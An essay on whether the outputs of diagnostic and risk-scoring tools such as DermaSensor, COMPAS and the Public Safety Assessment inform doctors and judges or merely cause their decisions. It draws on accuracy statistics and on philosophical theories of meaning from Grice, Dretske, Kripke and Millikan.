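# Do diagnostic and risk-scoring tools inform the professionals who use them, or only cause their decisions?

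## What the tools produce and what is in dispute

Diagnostic and risk-scoring tools estimate how likely something is in a single case, for example that a mole is cancerous or that the police will rearrest a defendant if a court releases him. Some are computer programs trained on thousands of past cases, and others are little more than checklists with points. Both kinds produce an output (a number, label, recommendation or marked image), which a professional with the authority to decide is supposed to read before doing so. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of experiments on such arrangements, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe the output as something people "can choose to follow or ignore".

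A person who follows a tool's output may or may not have learned anything from it. *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever's philosophical book about what the outputs of AI systems mean, gives two examples. In one, a doctor feeds a photograph of a mole into a program, which prints "Malignancy chance = 73%", and the doctor schedules surgery. In the other, a judge reads that a program called COMPAS rates a convicted man, Eric Loomis, as a high risk to reoffend, and sentences him to six years in prison partly for that reason. The patient and the prisoner can fairly ask whether the output informed the decision, as most people would assume, or merely pushed it one way, as a bad night's sleep might have done.

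### From a mole to a label

The program in the doctor's case is a neural network. A digital photograph is already a long list of numbers that record the colour at each point. The network passes this list through layers of small mathematical functions called neurons. Each neuron combines the results of the previous layer, giving some more weight than others, and the last layer produces one or a few numbers. As Cappelen and Dever explain, engineers set the weights using a database of old cases whose right answers they already have. They compare the network's output with the right answer, calculate the error, and have an algorithm adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. They repeat this many times. The makers pick a cut-off to turn the final number into a label, and the software prints one label for numbers above it and another for numbers below.

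Cappelen and Dever call the doctor's program SkinVision, after a real phone app, but the real app differs from their example. According to SkinVision's *For Healthcare Professionals*, the app uses ResNet-50, a standard image network, which the company trained on more than 200,000 images labelled by dermatologists. It displays "High risk", "Low risk" or "In review", with no mention of a percentage, and dermatologists check every high-risk and in-review case. Most of its users are not doctors. When SkinVision (2025) announced a Class IIa certificate under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, it described them as people deciding whether to seek medical advice.

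The Hospitalist reported in 2026 on a Dutch trial of the app with just over 19,000 adults, some of whom were randomly given free access. After a year, doctors had diagnosed skin cancer in 2.66% of the app group and 2.27% of the control group, but chance could explain the difference. Visits for harmless lesions were clearly more common in the app group, at 3.9% against 2.6%. The app therefore changed people's behaviour but had no detectable effect on how many cancers doctors found. The lead researcher, Marlies Wakkee, suspected that taking part in the trial had also made the control group unusually quick to see a doctor.

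DermaSensor is closer to the case of the doctor with the printout. In January 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2024) authorised this handheld device to help physicians who are not dermatologists decide whether to refer a patient aged 40 or over whose lesion already looks suspicious. It also has a CE mark in Europe (BioWorld, *Dermasensor receives CE mark for skin cancer detection device*). The device shines white light from a xenon lamp into the skin and collects the scattered light through an optical fibre, without taking a photograph. Software then compares the light at 47 wavelengths with patterns from malignant lesions, according to the company's brochure (DermaSensor, 2026). The company used machine learning to develop this proprietary classifier, which does not necessarily mean it is a neural network. The screen shows either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further", and the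 second label comes with a score from 1 to 10 for similarity to malignant lesions.

Some skin tools make decisions without a doctor. Twenty-four hospitals in Britain's National Health Service use the DERM system from Skin Analytics (2026), and in June 2026 the company launched a smartphone version that it describes as delivering "an autonomous clinical decision". The question of whether a tool informs the professional using it does not arise when no professional makes the decision.

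### From a criminal record to a score

COMPAS starts from a questionnaire and the person's criminal record. The software combines the weighted answers into a raw score, converts that score to a decile rank within a comparison group, and labels ranges of deciles "low", "medium" or "high". Cappelen and Dever call COMPAS a machine learning program, which is misleading if it suggests a neural network, since the calculation is closer to a weighted sum. Outsiders still cannot recalculate a particular score, because the vendor keeps the weights secret. Some American counties use COMPAS before trial as well as at sentencing.

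American courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a weighted checklist, when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Anyone can inspect the whole calculation in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). The PSA uses nine factors, all about age, the current charge and past record, to estimate the likelihood of three outcomes: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence.

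In a hypothetical case, police arrest a 21-year-old man for a non-violent offence. He has another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanor conviction, and one missed court date in the past two years. He gets four points toward his failure-to-appear score: one for the pending charge, one for the conviction and two for the missed date. These convert to a score of 4 on a scale of 1 to 6. He gets seven points toward his new-arrest score: two for being under 23, three for the pending charge, one for the misdemeanor and one for the missed date. These convert to a score of 5. He has two points on the violence scale, too few for the "violence flag". If he were 23, his new-arrest score would be 4.

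The points come from statistics on past defendants. A Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019) quotes one of the researchers, Lowenkamp, who explains that the developers rounded odds ratios from a logistic regression (roughly, how many times higher the odds of the outcome are for people with a given factor) to make scoring easier. Although the sums are simple, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids courts to calculate scores by hand, because of the risk of human error. It also requires courts to show the judge all three results separately, with the defendant's answers on each factor. A judge with a PSA report can therefore see how a score of 5 was reached in more detail than a judge with a COMPAS score can.

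Each local court system must draw up a "Release Conditions Matrix" that matches PSA scores to conditions of release, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*. Two counties could therefore attach different conditions to the same score of 5. Judges make the final decision, the organization says, and they typically also see the facts of the case, hear from both lawyers and learn about the defendant's job and family.

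The PSA remains in wide use. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) reports that 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts had adopted the PSA by December 2025.

The meaning of a risk score also depends on the outcome it predicts. The PSA's "new criminal arrest" outcome is based on arrests, and the police may arrest an innocent person or never catch a guilty one. Experiments on recidivism prediction also define recidivism in different ways. Lai and colleagues found that a common definition is a new arrest within two years, while other researchers set no time limit or count only violent offences.

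### Sensitivity, specificity and calibration

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that a tool flags, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it does not flag. According to the FDA's summary of the DermaSensor evidence, available as Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc.*, primary care physicians scanned and then biopsied 1,579 suspicious lesions. Pathologists found that 224 were cancers or severely atypical moles. The device had flagged 214 of these, a sensitivity of 95.5%. It had labelled only 281 of the 1,355 harmless lesions "Monitor", a specificity of 20.7%. The physicians, judging the same lesions without the device, had a sensitivity of 83.0% and a specificity of 54.2%.

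Raising the cut-off score increases specificity but lowers sensitivity. If the makers had reserved "Investigate Further" for lesions with a score of 6 or more, specificity in the same data would have been about 77%, but sensitivity would have fallen to about 68%, leaving 71 of the 224 dangerous lesions unflagged. The FDA accepted the device's low specificity because a missed cancer, particularly a melanoma, does far more harm than a needless referral. It reasoned similarly about a related class of devices, for physicians with training in skin cancer. *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (Federal Register, 2026) requires sensitivity above 90% for lesions with high potential to spread, or a clinically justified alternative.

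A label therefore combines an estimate about the lesion with somebody's judgement about which mistakes are worse. In the study, 214 of the 1,288 lesions labelled "Investigate Further" were dangerous, about 17%, so the label does not mean "probably cancer". A doctor who knew only that label had learned very little, because 14% of all the lesions were dangerous. She learned more from "Monitor", since only 10 of the 291 lesions with that label were dangerous, or 3.4%.

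Calibration applies to scores, not labels. Scores are well calibrated when they match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 73 of every 100 moles scored 73% are malignant. Good calibration alone does not make a tool useful. A program that printed "14%" for every lesion in the DermaSensor study would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but it would not have helped doctors tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

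DermaSensor's 1-to-10 score is not a probability, though a busy doctor could easily mistake it for one. About 28% of the lesions that scored 7 were dangerous, as were about 61% of those that scored 10. The FDA warns against applying these percentages in the clinic, because they depend on how common cancer is among the lesions that doctors choose to scan. The score is also inconsistent between scans. When physicians scanned a lesion twice, a score between 1 and 8 recurred less than 37.5% of the time.

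The PSA's scores are not percentages either, but researchers can look up what happened to the people who received them. In 10,872 felony cases from New Mexico, Severson and colleagues found that 90% of defendants with the lowest risk score for failing to appear came to court, against 48.5% of those with the highest. On the scale for new criminal activity, the share of defendants who stayed clear of it fell from 92% at the lowest score to about 60% at the highest. The violence flag predicted less well.

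### Causes, reasons and informing

A gap between 90% and 48.5% is good evidence that a score is related to the facts, but it does not establish that any judge used the score as information. Establishing that requires distinguishing a cause of a decision from a reason for it.

A cause of a decision is anything that helped bring it about, while a reason is a consideration that the person took to count in its favour. Suppose the program prints its 73% in red, and the colour alarms a nervous doctor into operating. The colour caused the surgery but was not her reason for it. Now suppose she operates because she thinks a 73% chance of cancer is too high to leave alone. The number is her reason, and it is also a cause, since she would have waited at 3%. Every output that informs a decision is also one of its causes. The dispute is over whether outputs are ever reasons as well, and there is an argument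 that they are only causes.

Accuracy figures alone cannot settle whether a tool informs doctors or only causes their decisions. In one study the FDA reviewed, 108 primary care physicians judged images of 50 lesions with and without DermaSensor's output. With the output, they referred 91.4% of the malignant lesions, up from 82.0%, and correctly declined to refer 32.4% of the benign ones, down from 44.2%. The output changed their decisions, but the figures could be the same whether the physicians reasoned from it or sometimes just gave in to it.

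An output informs a decision-maker when it bears on the facts of the case, changes what the person believes about the case, and affects the decision through that belief. An output that changes the decision by any other route has a merely causal influence. The first condition excludes a PSA score that a clerk calculated from the wrong man's file, even if the judge sincerely believes it. Belief includes degrees of confidence, so an output meets the second condition if it moves a doctor from suspecting that a mole is cancerous to being fairly sure of it. But if she would have operated whatever the screen showed, the output fails the third condition and did not inform her decision, even though she learned something about the mole from it.

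A doctor looks at a mole and thinks it is probably harmless. She then reads the program's output, 73%, looks again, allows for a slight blur in the photograph, and decides that cancer is more likely than not. She operates for that reason. If the program is reliable, this case meets all three conditions.

A colleague has the same program, which fills in a recommended action beside each score. At the end of a long clinic, he clicks "accept" without reading the screen. The output is as relevant to the facts as before, and it also controls what happens to the patient, because a lower score would have produced a different recommendation and he would have accepted that too. But it only causes his decision and does not inform him, because he has formed no belief about this mole and could not say afterwards whether he had ordered surgery or a check-up in six months. He may well believe that the program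 is usually right, but he cannot conclude anything about the patient from that belief until he knows what the program printed.

The judge who follows a score to avoid blame is harder to classify, because he reads the score and acts for a reason. He sees "high risk" and gives a longer sentence because he fears press criticism if he is lenient and the defendant reoffends. The score may also have persuaded him that the defendant is dangerous, but that belief doesn't affect his decision. He would impose the same sentence even if he discovered that the score belonged to someone else and was certain that nobody else would ever find out, since a journalist could still quote the words "high risk" from the file. The output fails the third condition because his reason for acting, though it involves the output, has to be about the defendant and is instead about his own exposure to blame.

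Doctors commonly fall somewhere between weighing a program's output against other evidence and simply clicking through. Such a doctor reads a score of 73%, adds no judgment of her own, concludes that the mole is probably malignant because the program has a good record, and operates. She bases her decision on a belief about the mole. Whether the output informed her depends on whether a number on a screen can support that belief.

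## The argument that outputs are only causes

An engineer might think that if the doctor removed a cancer, it hardly matters what the number on the screen meant to her. Cappelen and Dever give this attitude to Alfred, a fictional engineer who argues with a philosopher in the second chapter of *Making AI Intelligible*. They call his opinions a "caricatured summary" of attitudes they had met among AI developers, so there may not be a real engineer who holds all of them.

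Alfred threatens the rest of their book. As Nikhil Mahant explains in his review of Cappelen and Dever, the authors start from the premise that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human sentences, and then ask how the outputs come to have them. Alfred thinks there is nothing there to explain. The authors admit that they have not refuted him. In their last chapter they go further, calling the end of the dialogue self-serving and conceding that they did not do him justice. His case is worth rebuilding with some care, then. Put in order, it runs:

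1. The output is the end product of a calculation.
2. People who report what a program "says" about a mole or a defendant are therefore speaking loosely.
3. The tool exists to bring about right actions, such as the removal of malignant moles.
4. Any mechanism that brings about those actions will do.
5. What the doctor or judge learns from the output, if anything, therefore does not matter.

The list mixes a claim about what outputs are with a claim about what tools are for, and a person could accept either without the other.

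### "Just" a calculation

Alfred is right that the output comes from a calculation. The mole program multiplies and adds, and the PSA adds up points. But it does not follow that the output is only the result of a calculation. Cappelen and Dever call this inference the "just an X" fallacy in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), their later book about language models. For example, a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars.

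A more careful sceptic could add that the calculation fully explains everything the system does. Cappelen and Dever reply that the sceptic must then say whether "everything" includes understanding and answering questions. If it does, he has granted the abilities he meant to deny. If it doesn't, he has assumed that the system lacks them, which is what he had to show.

*Going Whole Hog* makes that reply about chatbots, in support of a very strong thesis. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), it is unusual in defending AI mentality across the board, though it stays neutral on consciousness, while most writers argue about one mental capacity at a time. A risk score can be more than a calculation even if that thesis is false. The PSA's arithmetic completely explains why the 21-year-old defendant scores 5 for new arrests. But a judge would want to know that defendants with high scores got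 into new trouble more often than defendants with low ones, as Severson and colleagues found in New Mexico, and the arithmetic does not explain that. To explain it, a researcher would have to look at young men, pending charges and police practice.

Alfred can agree with all this and still object to the word "says". On his view, a nurse who reports that the program says the mole is probably malignant is speaking loosely, like someone who says it is three o'clock when it is 3:04. Cappelen and Dever apply several philosophical tests for loose talk to the sentence "ChatGPT understands questions". One test is whether speakers retract when pressed, as the person who said three o'clock does when she corrects herself to 3:04. Another uses "slack regulators", words like "exactly" that rule out loose readings. If someone asks the nurse whether the program says exactly that, she will probably look at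 the screen again and read out the number, but she is unlikely to take back the claim that the program says something.

These tests only record how people talk, and a whole hospital could talk as if something false were true. A better test is to ask Alfred for the strict version, as someone who said "three o'clock" can replace it with "3.04". If "the program says this mole is probably malignant" is loose, the obvious replacement is "about 73 of every 100 moles with this number turn out to be malignant". That sentence doesn't credit the program with speech, but it still gives a doctor who believes it some reason to worry about the mole in front of her. So even if Alfred is right that the program doesn't say anything, its number still carries information about the mole, just as smoke is evidence of fire.

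### Whether a person does the saying

Alfred has two fallback positions. Both allow that someone says the mole is malignant, but only a person, from whom the output gets its meaning. That person might be the user, as when a doctor tells a patient that he probably has cancer, or a judge declares a defendant dangerous, and means it in the ordinary way. Or it might be the programmer, who chose the words that appear on the screen.

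Although the doctor signs the form and the judge pronounces the sentence, an output can't mean whatever its user takes it to mean, because users can misunderstand it. A doctor who takes a DermaSensor score of 7 for a 70% chance of cancer has read the digit correctly but misunderstood the score. Her mistake is easier to explain if the programmer gives the score its meaning, since DermaSensor's makers decided that it would express similarity to malignant lesions. But neither the doctor nor the makers decided that 28% of the lesions with a score of 7 in the company's study would be dangerous. The patient would most like to know that figure, and it doesn't depend on what anyone meant.

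Cappelen and Dever imagine a perverse programmer who makes the mole program print a murder verdict. Suppose he leaves the network and its weights alone and changes only the text, so that the screen reads "Guilty of murder" when a mole scores above the cut-off. If the programmer determines what the system says, then the system is now accusing a patient with a bad mole of murder, though its only input is pictures of skin. The programmer himself can certainly accuse the patient, who could sue him for it, but it is very hard to believe that the system has found the patient guilty of anything.

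The user's interpretation can't settle what the output means in this case either. A locum who has not heard about the prank thinks the output means that the patient is a murderer. A colleague who has heard about it takes the same words to mean "malignant" and books the surgery. If the user's interpretation settled the meaning, the output would mean both things, depending on who read it. Only the colleague has learned something about the mole, and she learned it from the connection between the network's final number and malignancy, which the programmer did not change. Cappelen and Dever therefore look to the system's history and its connections with the world for what gives an output its content, rather than to the minds of the user or programmer.

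The prank also causes trouble for Alfred's claim that any mechanism will do. A doctor who takes "Guilty of murder" at face value won't remove the mole. She removes it when the screen shows "Malignancy chance = 73%" because she can read and knows what malignancy is. So an engineer who wants the surgery to happen has to consider how the doctor will understand the screen.

He could get round this by training doctors to operate whenever they see the word "murder", without knowing why. Outputs would then be what the dialogue calls "causal prods". A clinic could run this way, but it would differ from one in which doctors read the screen and draw a conclusion.

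### Hammers, calculators and a beep

Alfred would rather compare the program to a hammer, which drives nails but doesn't mean anything. The obvious objection is that people consult a diagnostic program to find something out, which is not what a hammer is for.

Alfred also sees no need for a theory of what the numbers on a pocket calculator mean. In another of his examples, a car beeps when a pedestrian is in the way, and the driver brakes. It makes no difference to the pedestrian whether the beep meant "there is someone in front of you" or nothing.

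The beep is his best example. The right response is always the same, and the driver has no time to think about it. An engineer who knows this can design the beep just to make the driver brake, or have the car brake by itself.

The calculator is a much worse example for him. Suppose it displays 144. One person uses the number to order tiles and another to check a builder's bill. The manufacturer cannot know what either of them ought to do, so it cannot design the display to make them do it. It can only make a machine that calculates correctly and let customers decide what to do with the result.

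Most risk scores resemble the calculator. A 73% chance of malignancy is a good reason to operate on a healthy man of fifty, but it may not be for a woman of ninety-four with heart failure who has said she wants no more operations. Two counties can attach different pretrial release conditions to the same PSA score. The makers of these scores could not have designed them to produce the right action, because the right action depends on facts the scores leave out. DermaSensor's "Investigate Further" is closer to the beep because it names the action, and it gave doctors almost no information about the lesion.

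Calling a decision "right" also requires a standard. If removing the mole was right, it was because the mole was malignant and surgery would do more good than harm. So Alfred cannot explain what the tool is for without mentioning the fact he says the doctor did not need to learn. He can answer that someone must know the standard but that it doesn't have to be the doctor. Engineers can test the program against biopsies, adjust it until its use leads doctors to remove the right moles, and then hand it over.

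This answer works fairly well in dermatology but poorly in court, because no laboratory test can show whether six years was the right sentence for Eric Loomis. Engineers can check whether the police rearrested people with similar scores, but a just sentence depends on more than the chance of a new arrest. If engineers tune a tool until judges do "the right thing" anyway, the engineers rather than the judges have decided what the right thing is.

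Even if everyone agrees on the standard and the prods work, there is still the complaint that people would lose their reasoned engagement with their own decisions and keep making the right ones without knowing why. Cappelen and Dever's dialogue includes a comparison with the immune system, which supports Alfred's position better than the comparison with the hammer does. An immune system clears an infection without giving its owner any beliefs about it, and few people feel deprived by the lack of those beliefs.

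Most patients would probably rather have a cancerous mole removed than have a doctor who understood why she removed it, and some tools already act without a clinician reading the output. A defendant has more reason to object, because people expect a judge to explain a sentence to the person who will serve it. If a score merely caused the judge's decision, he has no explanation to give. He could report that he saw "high risk" on the screen and then found himself saying "six years", but that would describe what happened to him without giving a reason for the sentence.

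### When the tool is wrong

Alfred's argument is most persuasive when the tool is right. In the company's study of 1,579 lesions, DermaSensor labelled ten dangerous ones "Monitor". A doctor looking at one of those ten should resist the output, which requires her to notice that something is wrong.

Suppose a tool labels a lesion harmless, but the doctor using it is worried by the lesion's ragged edge. She has conflicting evidence about whether the lesion is dangerous, and she can ask which piece to trust. She may have pressed the probe at a bad angle, or ragged edges may be common in this kind of harmless growth. If the label were only a cause of her decision, she could not ask this. The label and the edge would push her in opposite directions, and she would follow the stronger push, whether or not it came from the better evidence.

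Three of the 21-year-old defendant's seven points on the new-arrest scale come from the pending charge. Suppose that prosecutors dropped that charge a week ago and the court's database has not been updated. If the judge sees the charge in her PSA report and remembers that prosecutors dropped it, she can work out that a score of 5 is too high. She can do so because she treats the score as an estimate based on particular facts about him, whereas a judge who had only formed a habit of detaining defendants who score 5 would still detain him.

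Alfred can reply that we can deal with a faulty mechanism by adding another one. A second program could check the device's readings for signs of a bad scan, or compare the pending charges with the prosecutors' records every night. Engineers should build such checks, but each covers only a fault that somebody foresaw. Hospitals and courts keep a professional involved partly to catch the rest.

His stronger reply is that doctors may be bad at noticing errors and may overrule good outputs more often than they catch bad ones, in which case more patients would live if doctors always followed the output. This could well be true of some tools, and only experiments can settle it. If it is true, a hospital has a reason to take the decision away from the doctor, but no reason to think she learned nothing from the score, since a doctor can learn something from a score and then foolishly ignore it.

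### From "a cause" to "only a cause"

Alfred's opponent can also ask why he applies his argument only to machines. When a consultant looks at a mole and tells the doctor, "That's a melanoma," sound waves reach the doctor's ear, neurons fire, and she books the surgery. Someone could describe this whole sequence without mentioning what the consultant meant, so talk of content may be as dispensable for people as it is for programs.

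Alfred could take this as a refutation, since he presumably thinks he is saying something when he argues with philosophers. If he accepted it instead, his position would be consistent, but he would no longer have a complaint about machines in particular. The patient wanted to know whether the program's output had influenced the doctor as a consultant's opinion does or as a bad night's sleep does. Calling all three causes doesn't answer his question. The consultant would probably have said something else if the mole had been harmless, whereas the doctor would have slept just as badly. Alfred needs some way to mark that difference, and he can then ask whether the program's output belongs with the consultant's opinion or with the bad night's sleep.

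The American philosopher Donald Davidson made arguments that support both sides of this dispute. In a 1963 paper, he argued that reasons explain actions by causing them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Donald Davidson*). On that view, a cause of the surgery can also be the doctor's reason for it. Twenty years later, he took a position closer to Alfred's, arguing that sensations cause beliefs but cannot justify them, because an account of what caused a belief doesn't show why anyone should hold it.

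Howard-Snyder, in *On an 'Unintelligible' Idea*, replies that this argument fails on either of two readings. If Davidson means that a sensation can be related to a belief only by causing it, he is wrong. The sensation may also make the belief very likely to be true, for example, or it may be one the person would not have had if the belief were false. If Davidson means only that causing is one relation among several, his conclusion does not follow, because one of the others might justify the belief. Howard-Snyder points out that nobody claimed a sensation justifies a belief merely by causing it.

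The same reply works for a printed score as for a sensation. The score causes the doctor to believe that the mole is probably malignant, and if the program is reliable, it also makes that belief more likely to be true. If a clerk calculates a PSA score from the wrong man's file, the score can cause a judge's belief just as effectively, but it doesn't make any belief about the defendant more likely to be true. Alfred cannot distinguish this score from a reliable one in terms of prods and mechanisms, even though the defendant's liberty may depend on the difference.

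This reply is limited because philosophers who agree with Howard-Snyder that some further relation is needed disagree about which one. Some think the belief only has to come from a reliable process. Others would also ask whether the doctor has good reason to distrust the score or has been careless in believing it. A doctor who trusts a program she knows nothing about, but that happens to be excellent, would meet the first requirement and might not meet the second.

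Alfred's argument is stronger when it concerns what should matter to a designer. Suppose an engineer must choose between a screen that doctors understand and one that baffles them but saves more patients. She has a strong case for building the second. But her priorities don't settle whether doctors get any information from the screen. People can learn what twelve times twelve is from a calculator even if the company that made it cares only about sales.

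To show that the tools don't inform professionals, Alfred would have to argue that the tools' outputs have nothing to do with the facts, that doctors and judges form no beliefs from them, or that those beliefs don't affect their decisions. The first claim is implausible for a tool with a good record. The other two are about doctors and judges, so he cannot establish them by observing that the program is only calculating, and the answer may vary from one clinic or courtroom to the next.

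## What could make a score mean something

Cappelen and Dever introduce the idea of content by contrasting a sentence with a sock. The sentence "This mole is malignant" has content because it represents a mole as being a certain way, and so it can be false. A sock has no content because it isn't about anything. As a physical object, the sentence is only ink on paper, so something other than the ink must give it content. The same sort of thing might give content to a line of text on a doctor's screen.

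A score could inform a doctor the way a rash does, without having content that could be true or false. But people also say that tools make mistakes, and they publish error rates to show how often. If a tool's outputs are like rashes, they can mislead a doctor, but strictly they can't be false.

### Why smoke is never wrong

In a 1957 paper called "Meaning", the British philosopher Paul Grice distinguished two kinds of meaning. His examples were spots on the skin that mean measles and three rings on the bell of a bus that mean the bus is full. If the patient turns out not to have measles, the spots didn't mean measles, even if they seemed to. But if a careless conductor rings three times on a half-empty bus, the rings still mean that it is full. Grice called the meaning of the spots natural and that of the rings, which words share, non-natural.

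Grice explained non-natural meaning by what people intend. Roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance when she intends her audience to believe it, partly because they recognise this intention. The mole program presumably has no intentions about doctors. So if its output means "malignant" in the way that the word does, something other than its own intentions has to explain why.

Perhaps natural meaning is enough. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the American philosopher Fred Dretske gave an exact account of something very like it. For a receiver who already knows k, a signal r carries the information that a thing is F when P(F | r, k) = 1 and P(F | k) is less than 1. The signal makes certain something that was not certain before. The link between signal and fact has to be lawful rather than lucky, as it is between a working fuel gauge and the fuel in the tank.

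Requiring certainty is strict, but Dretske had reasons for it. Suppose a probability of 0.95 were enough, and a device gave each of a patient's two moles a 0.95 probability of being harmless. If the moles are independent, the probability that both are harmless is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, which is below the threshold. The patient would then have the information that the left mole is harmless and the information that the right one is, but not that both are.

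By this standard, almost no diagnostic output carries the information that a lesion is dangerous. DermaSensor's "Investigate Further" result could at most carry the information that the lesion belongs to a group in which about 17% are dangerous.

If we drop the demand for certainty and say that an output means whatever it correlates with best, we can turn any mistake into a correct output by expanding the output's meaning to include the cases that caused it. Suppose a program prints "Malignant" for melanomas and, just as reliably, for a certain harmless growth that is dark and crusty. "Malignant" then correlates better with "melanoma or crusty growth" than with melanoma alone, so it would mean that the lesion is one or the other, and it would be true every time. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

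If DermaSensor's label were about some optical pattern that dangerous and harmless lesions share, rather than about danger, flagging harmless lesions would not be an error, and the device's specificity would not measure anything. But the device tracks that pattern better than it tracks danger, so using correlation to decide what the label is about gives the wrong answer.

Dretske saw the problem and suggested that a signal gets its content during a period of learning, when a supervised learner comes to use the signal only for the right things. Once the supervision ends, the learner can use the signal wrongly. Engineers train and then release neural networks in much the same way.

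Another American philosopher, Jerry Fodor, objected that there is no principled way to say when learning ends, and that the learner was already liable to make the mistake while the teacher was there. If the training photographs included no crusty growths, the program would have classified one as malignant on the last day of training just as readily as on its first day in the clinic. An engineer will reply that this would have been a mistake during training too, because she would have labelled the photograph "benign" and adjusted the weights. That is a good reply, but it relies on a person outside the network and on a label that already means something.

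### Looking outside the program

Cappelen and Dever accept that consequence and build on it. They are externalists, who think that what a word means depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. In the classic argument for externalism, Hilary Putnam imagines a distant planet whose lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. A person there could match a person on Earth in every internal respect that matters, yet the word "water" would refer to a different liquid for each of them.

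For an equivalent case with programs, suppose that two companies, by an unlikely coincidence, end up with networks that have identical weights. One company trained its network to detect cancer in pictures of moles, and the other trained its network to detect mould in pictures of stained cloth. Given the same brown blotch, both networks produce 0.73. The number concerns cancer in the clinic and mould in the textile factory, even though the two calculations are identical. The systems differ only in their histories and surroundings, which is where Cappelen and Dever look for content.

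Existing externalist theories are about people, and they mention perception, intention and other things that a program may not have. Cappelen and Dever propose to make these theories less human-centred by asking what a human feature contributes to meaning and whether something else could do the same. Their later paper, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), gives an example from metasemantics, the study of what gives words their meanings. On a theory in the style of Donald Davidson, a speaker's words mean whatever makes the best sense of how she acts, given what she perceives. A system that neither perceives nor acts would need a different theory, perhaps one that replaces perception with data input and action with data output. A footnote raises the possibility that a single, more general theory with adjustable parts could cover both people and machines.

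Philosophers who adjust theories in this way can produce many of them, so they need a way to choose. Davidson advised interpreting speakers so that most of their beliefs come out true. Timothy Williamson prefers interpretations that credit speakers with as much knowledge as possible. Neither approach helps much with a program that may have no beliefs or knowledge. Cappelen and Dever therefore prefer the theory that gives the most knowledge to the people who interpret the outputs. A theory on which every output described the colours in the photograph would make the outputs reliably true, but a doctor who adopted it would learn only what she could already see.

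One could raise the disjunction problem again against this principle, because a doctor who reads "Malignant" as "melanoma or crusty growth" will never get a false belief from it, while one who reads it as "malignant" sometimes will. But the principle is meant to choose a general theory of how outputs get their content, and such a theory can't be tailored to one program's mistakes. A doctor also couldn't use the tailored reading until somebody had discovered those mistakes. This reply is weaker for faults that everyone knows about. If every dermatologist has heard about the crusty growths, the disjunctive reading probably does give them more knowledge, and the principle offers little reason to reject it.

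Nikhil Mahant describes Cappelen and Dever's book, in his review, as offering high-level observations about how an account of AI content should proceed. That seems a fair description of their principle, which isn't enough by itself to determine what any output means. Cappelen and Dever get the detail by adapting two older theories.

### How "high risk" could get its meaning

One of these is Saul Kripke's account of names and words for kinds of thing. Somebody introduces the word "gold" for the metal in front of her. Other people learn the word from her, intending to use it for the same metal, and pass it on. Centuries later, a man with many false beliefs about gold can still talk about it, because his use of the word traces back through this chain to the original samples. He would also be wrong to call a lump of pyrite gold, however closely it resembles gold.

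Cappelen and Dever apply the account to the words "high risk", as printed by SmartCredit, an imaginary program that rates people who want loans. Human assessors supplied the scores on which its makers trained it. The steps are roughly these:

1. The makers collect the files of past applicants, some of whom the assessors judged to be a high risk.
2. Training links one of the program's outputs to those applicants. This does the work of introducing a word for some samples, though the program intends nothing.
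3. The bank installs copies of the trained program in its branches, and copying preserves the link as a chain of speakers does.
4. The program processes a new applicant's file and prints "high risk". The output attributes to her what the high-risk applicants in the files had in common. If she doesn't have it, the output is false.

The mole program fits this pattern well. Its makers linked an output to photographs of malignant moles, so the output is about whatever kind of thing those moles were. A crusty growth is not of that kind, even if it triggers the same output, so the output can again be false.

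However, some training files may have mistaken labels or describe people who never existed. Cappelen and Dever consider both problems. A few mistaken labels should do no harm, just as "gold" would still have referred to gold if the first samples had included a little pyrite. But if half the moles labelled "malignant" were benign, it would be much less clear which kind the output was linked to. Fictional cases are more awkward, because Kripke's story starts with a real sample and an invented applicant can't default on anything. Still, whoever invents useful applicants must know something about real ones. The score could be linked to risk through that person, as a child can learn the word "tiger" from a drawing by someone who has been to a zoo.

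Recidivism scores fit the pattern less well. The researchers behind the Public Safety Assessment started with records of what defendants went on to do, not with defendants whom somebody had already called high-risk. Kripke's account can explain what the score is a risk *of*, because the records link it to an outcome such as a new arrest. It doesn't explain where "high" risk begins. The makers of COMPAS decided that themselves when they chose which deciles would get the label. Nobody could have discovered it by studying defendants, the way chemists discovered what gold is by studying samples of it.

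### What the program is for

An output also has to apply its words to a particular person. The words "high risk" on a rubber stamp, for example, are neither true nor false until someone stamps them on a file. Some philosophers hold that a human speaker applies words to a thing through a mental act of attributing a property to it. Cappelen and Dever appeal to function instead, so they don't have to find such an act inside a program. On their account, the output attributes high risk to an applicant because the system's designed function is to produce that output when the applicant is a high risk.

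The idea comes from biology, and its best-known version is Ruth Millikan's. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which led to more hearts. A diseased heart that pumps badly still has this function. In the same way, a program that prints "Malignant" for a freckle still has the function of printing it for malignant moles.

Suppose the doctors who took the training photographs tended to lay a ruler beside moles that worried them. The network may then have learned to raise its score when it detects a ruler. On a pure correlation theory, the score is then partly about rulers. On the functional theory, it is still about malignancy, so a high score that a benign mole gets because of a ruler is false. A doctor or patient would want the functional answer.

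Fodor thought that functions were too vague to determine what a state represents, and his example was a frog. Frogs flick their tongues at small dark things that move past them. In a pond these are nearly always flies, but a frog will snap at a lead pellet too. The frog has made a mistake if its brain state represents a fly, but not if the state represents a small dark moving thing. Evolution would have produced the same frog in either case, so what the state evolved to do doesn't settle which of the two it represents.

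Training has the same limitation. If every label in a database is correct, "malignant" and "labelled malignant by a dermatologist" apply to the same photographs. Whichever the engineers have in mind, the error on each photograph is the same, so the algorithm arrives at the same weights.

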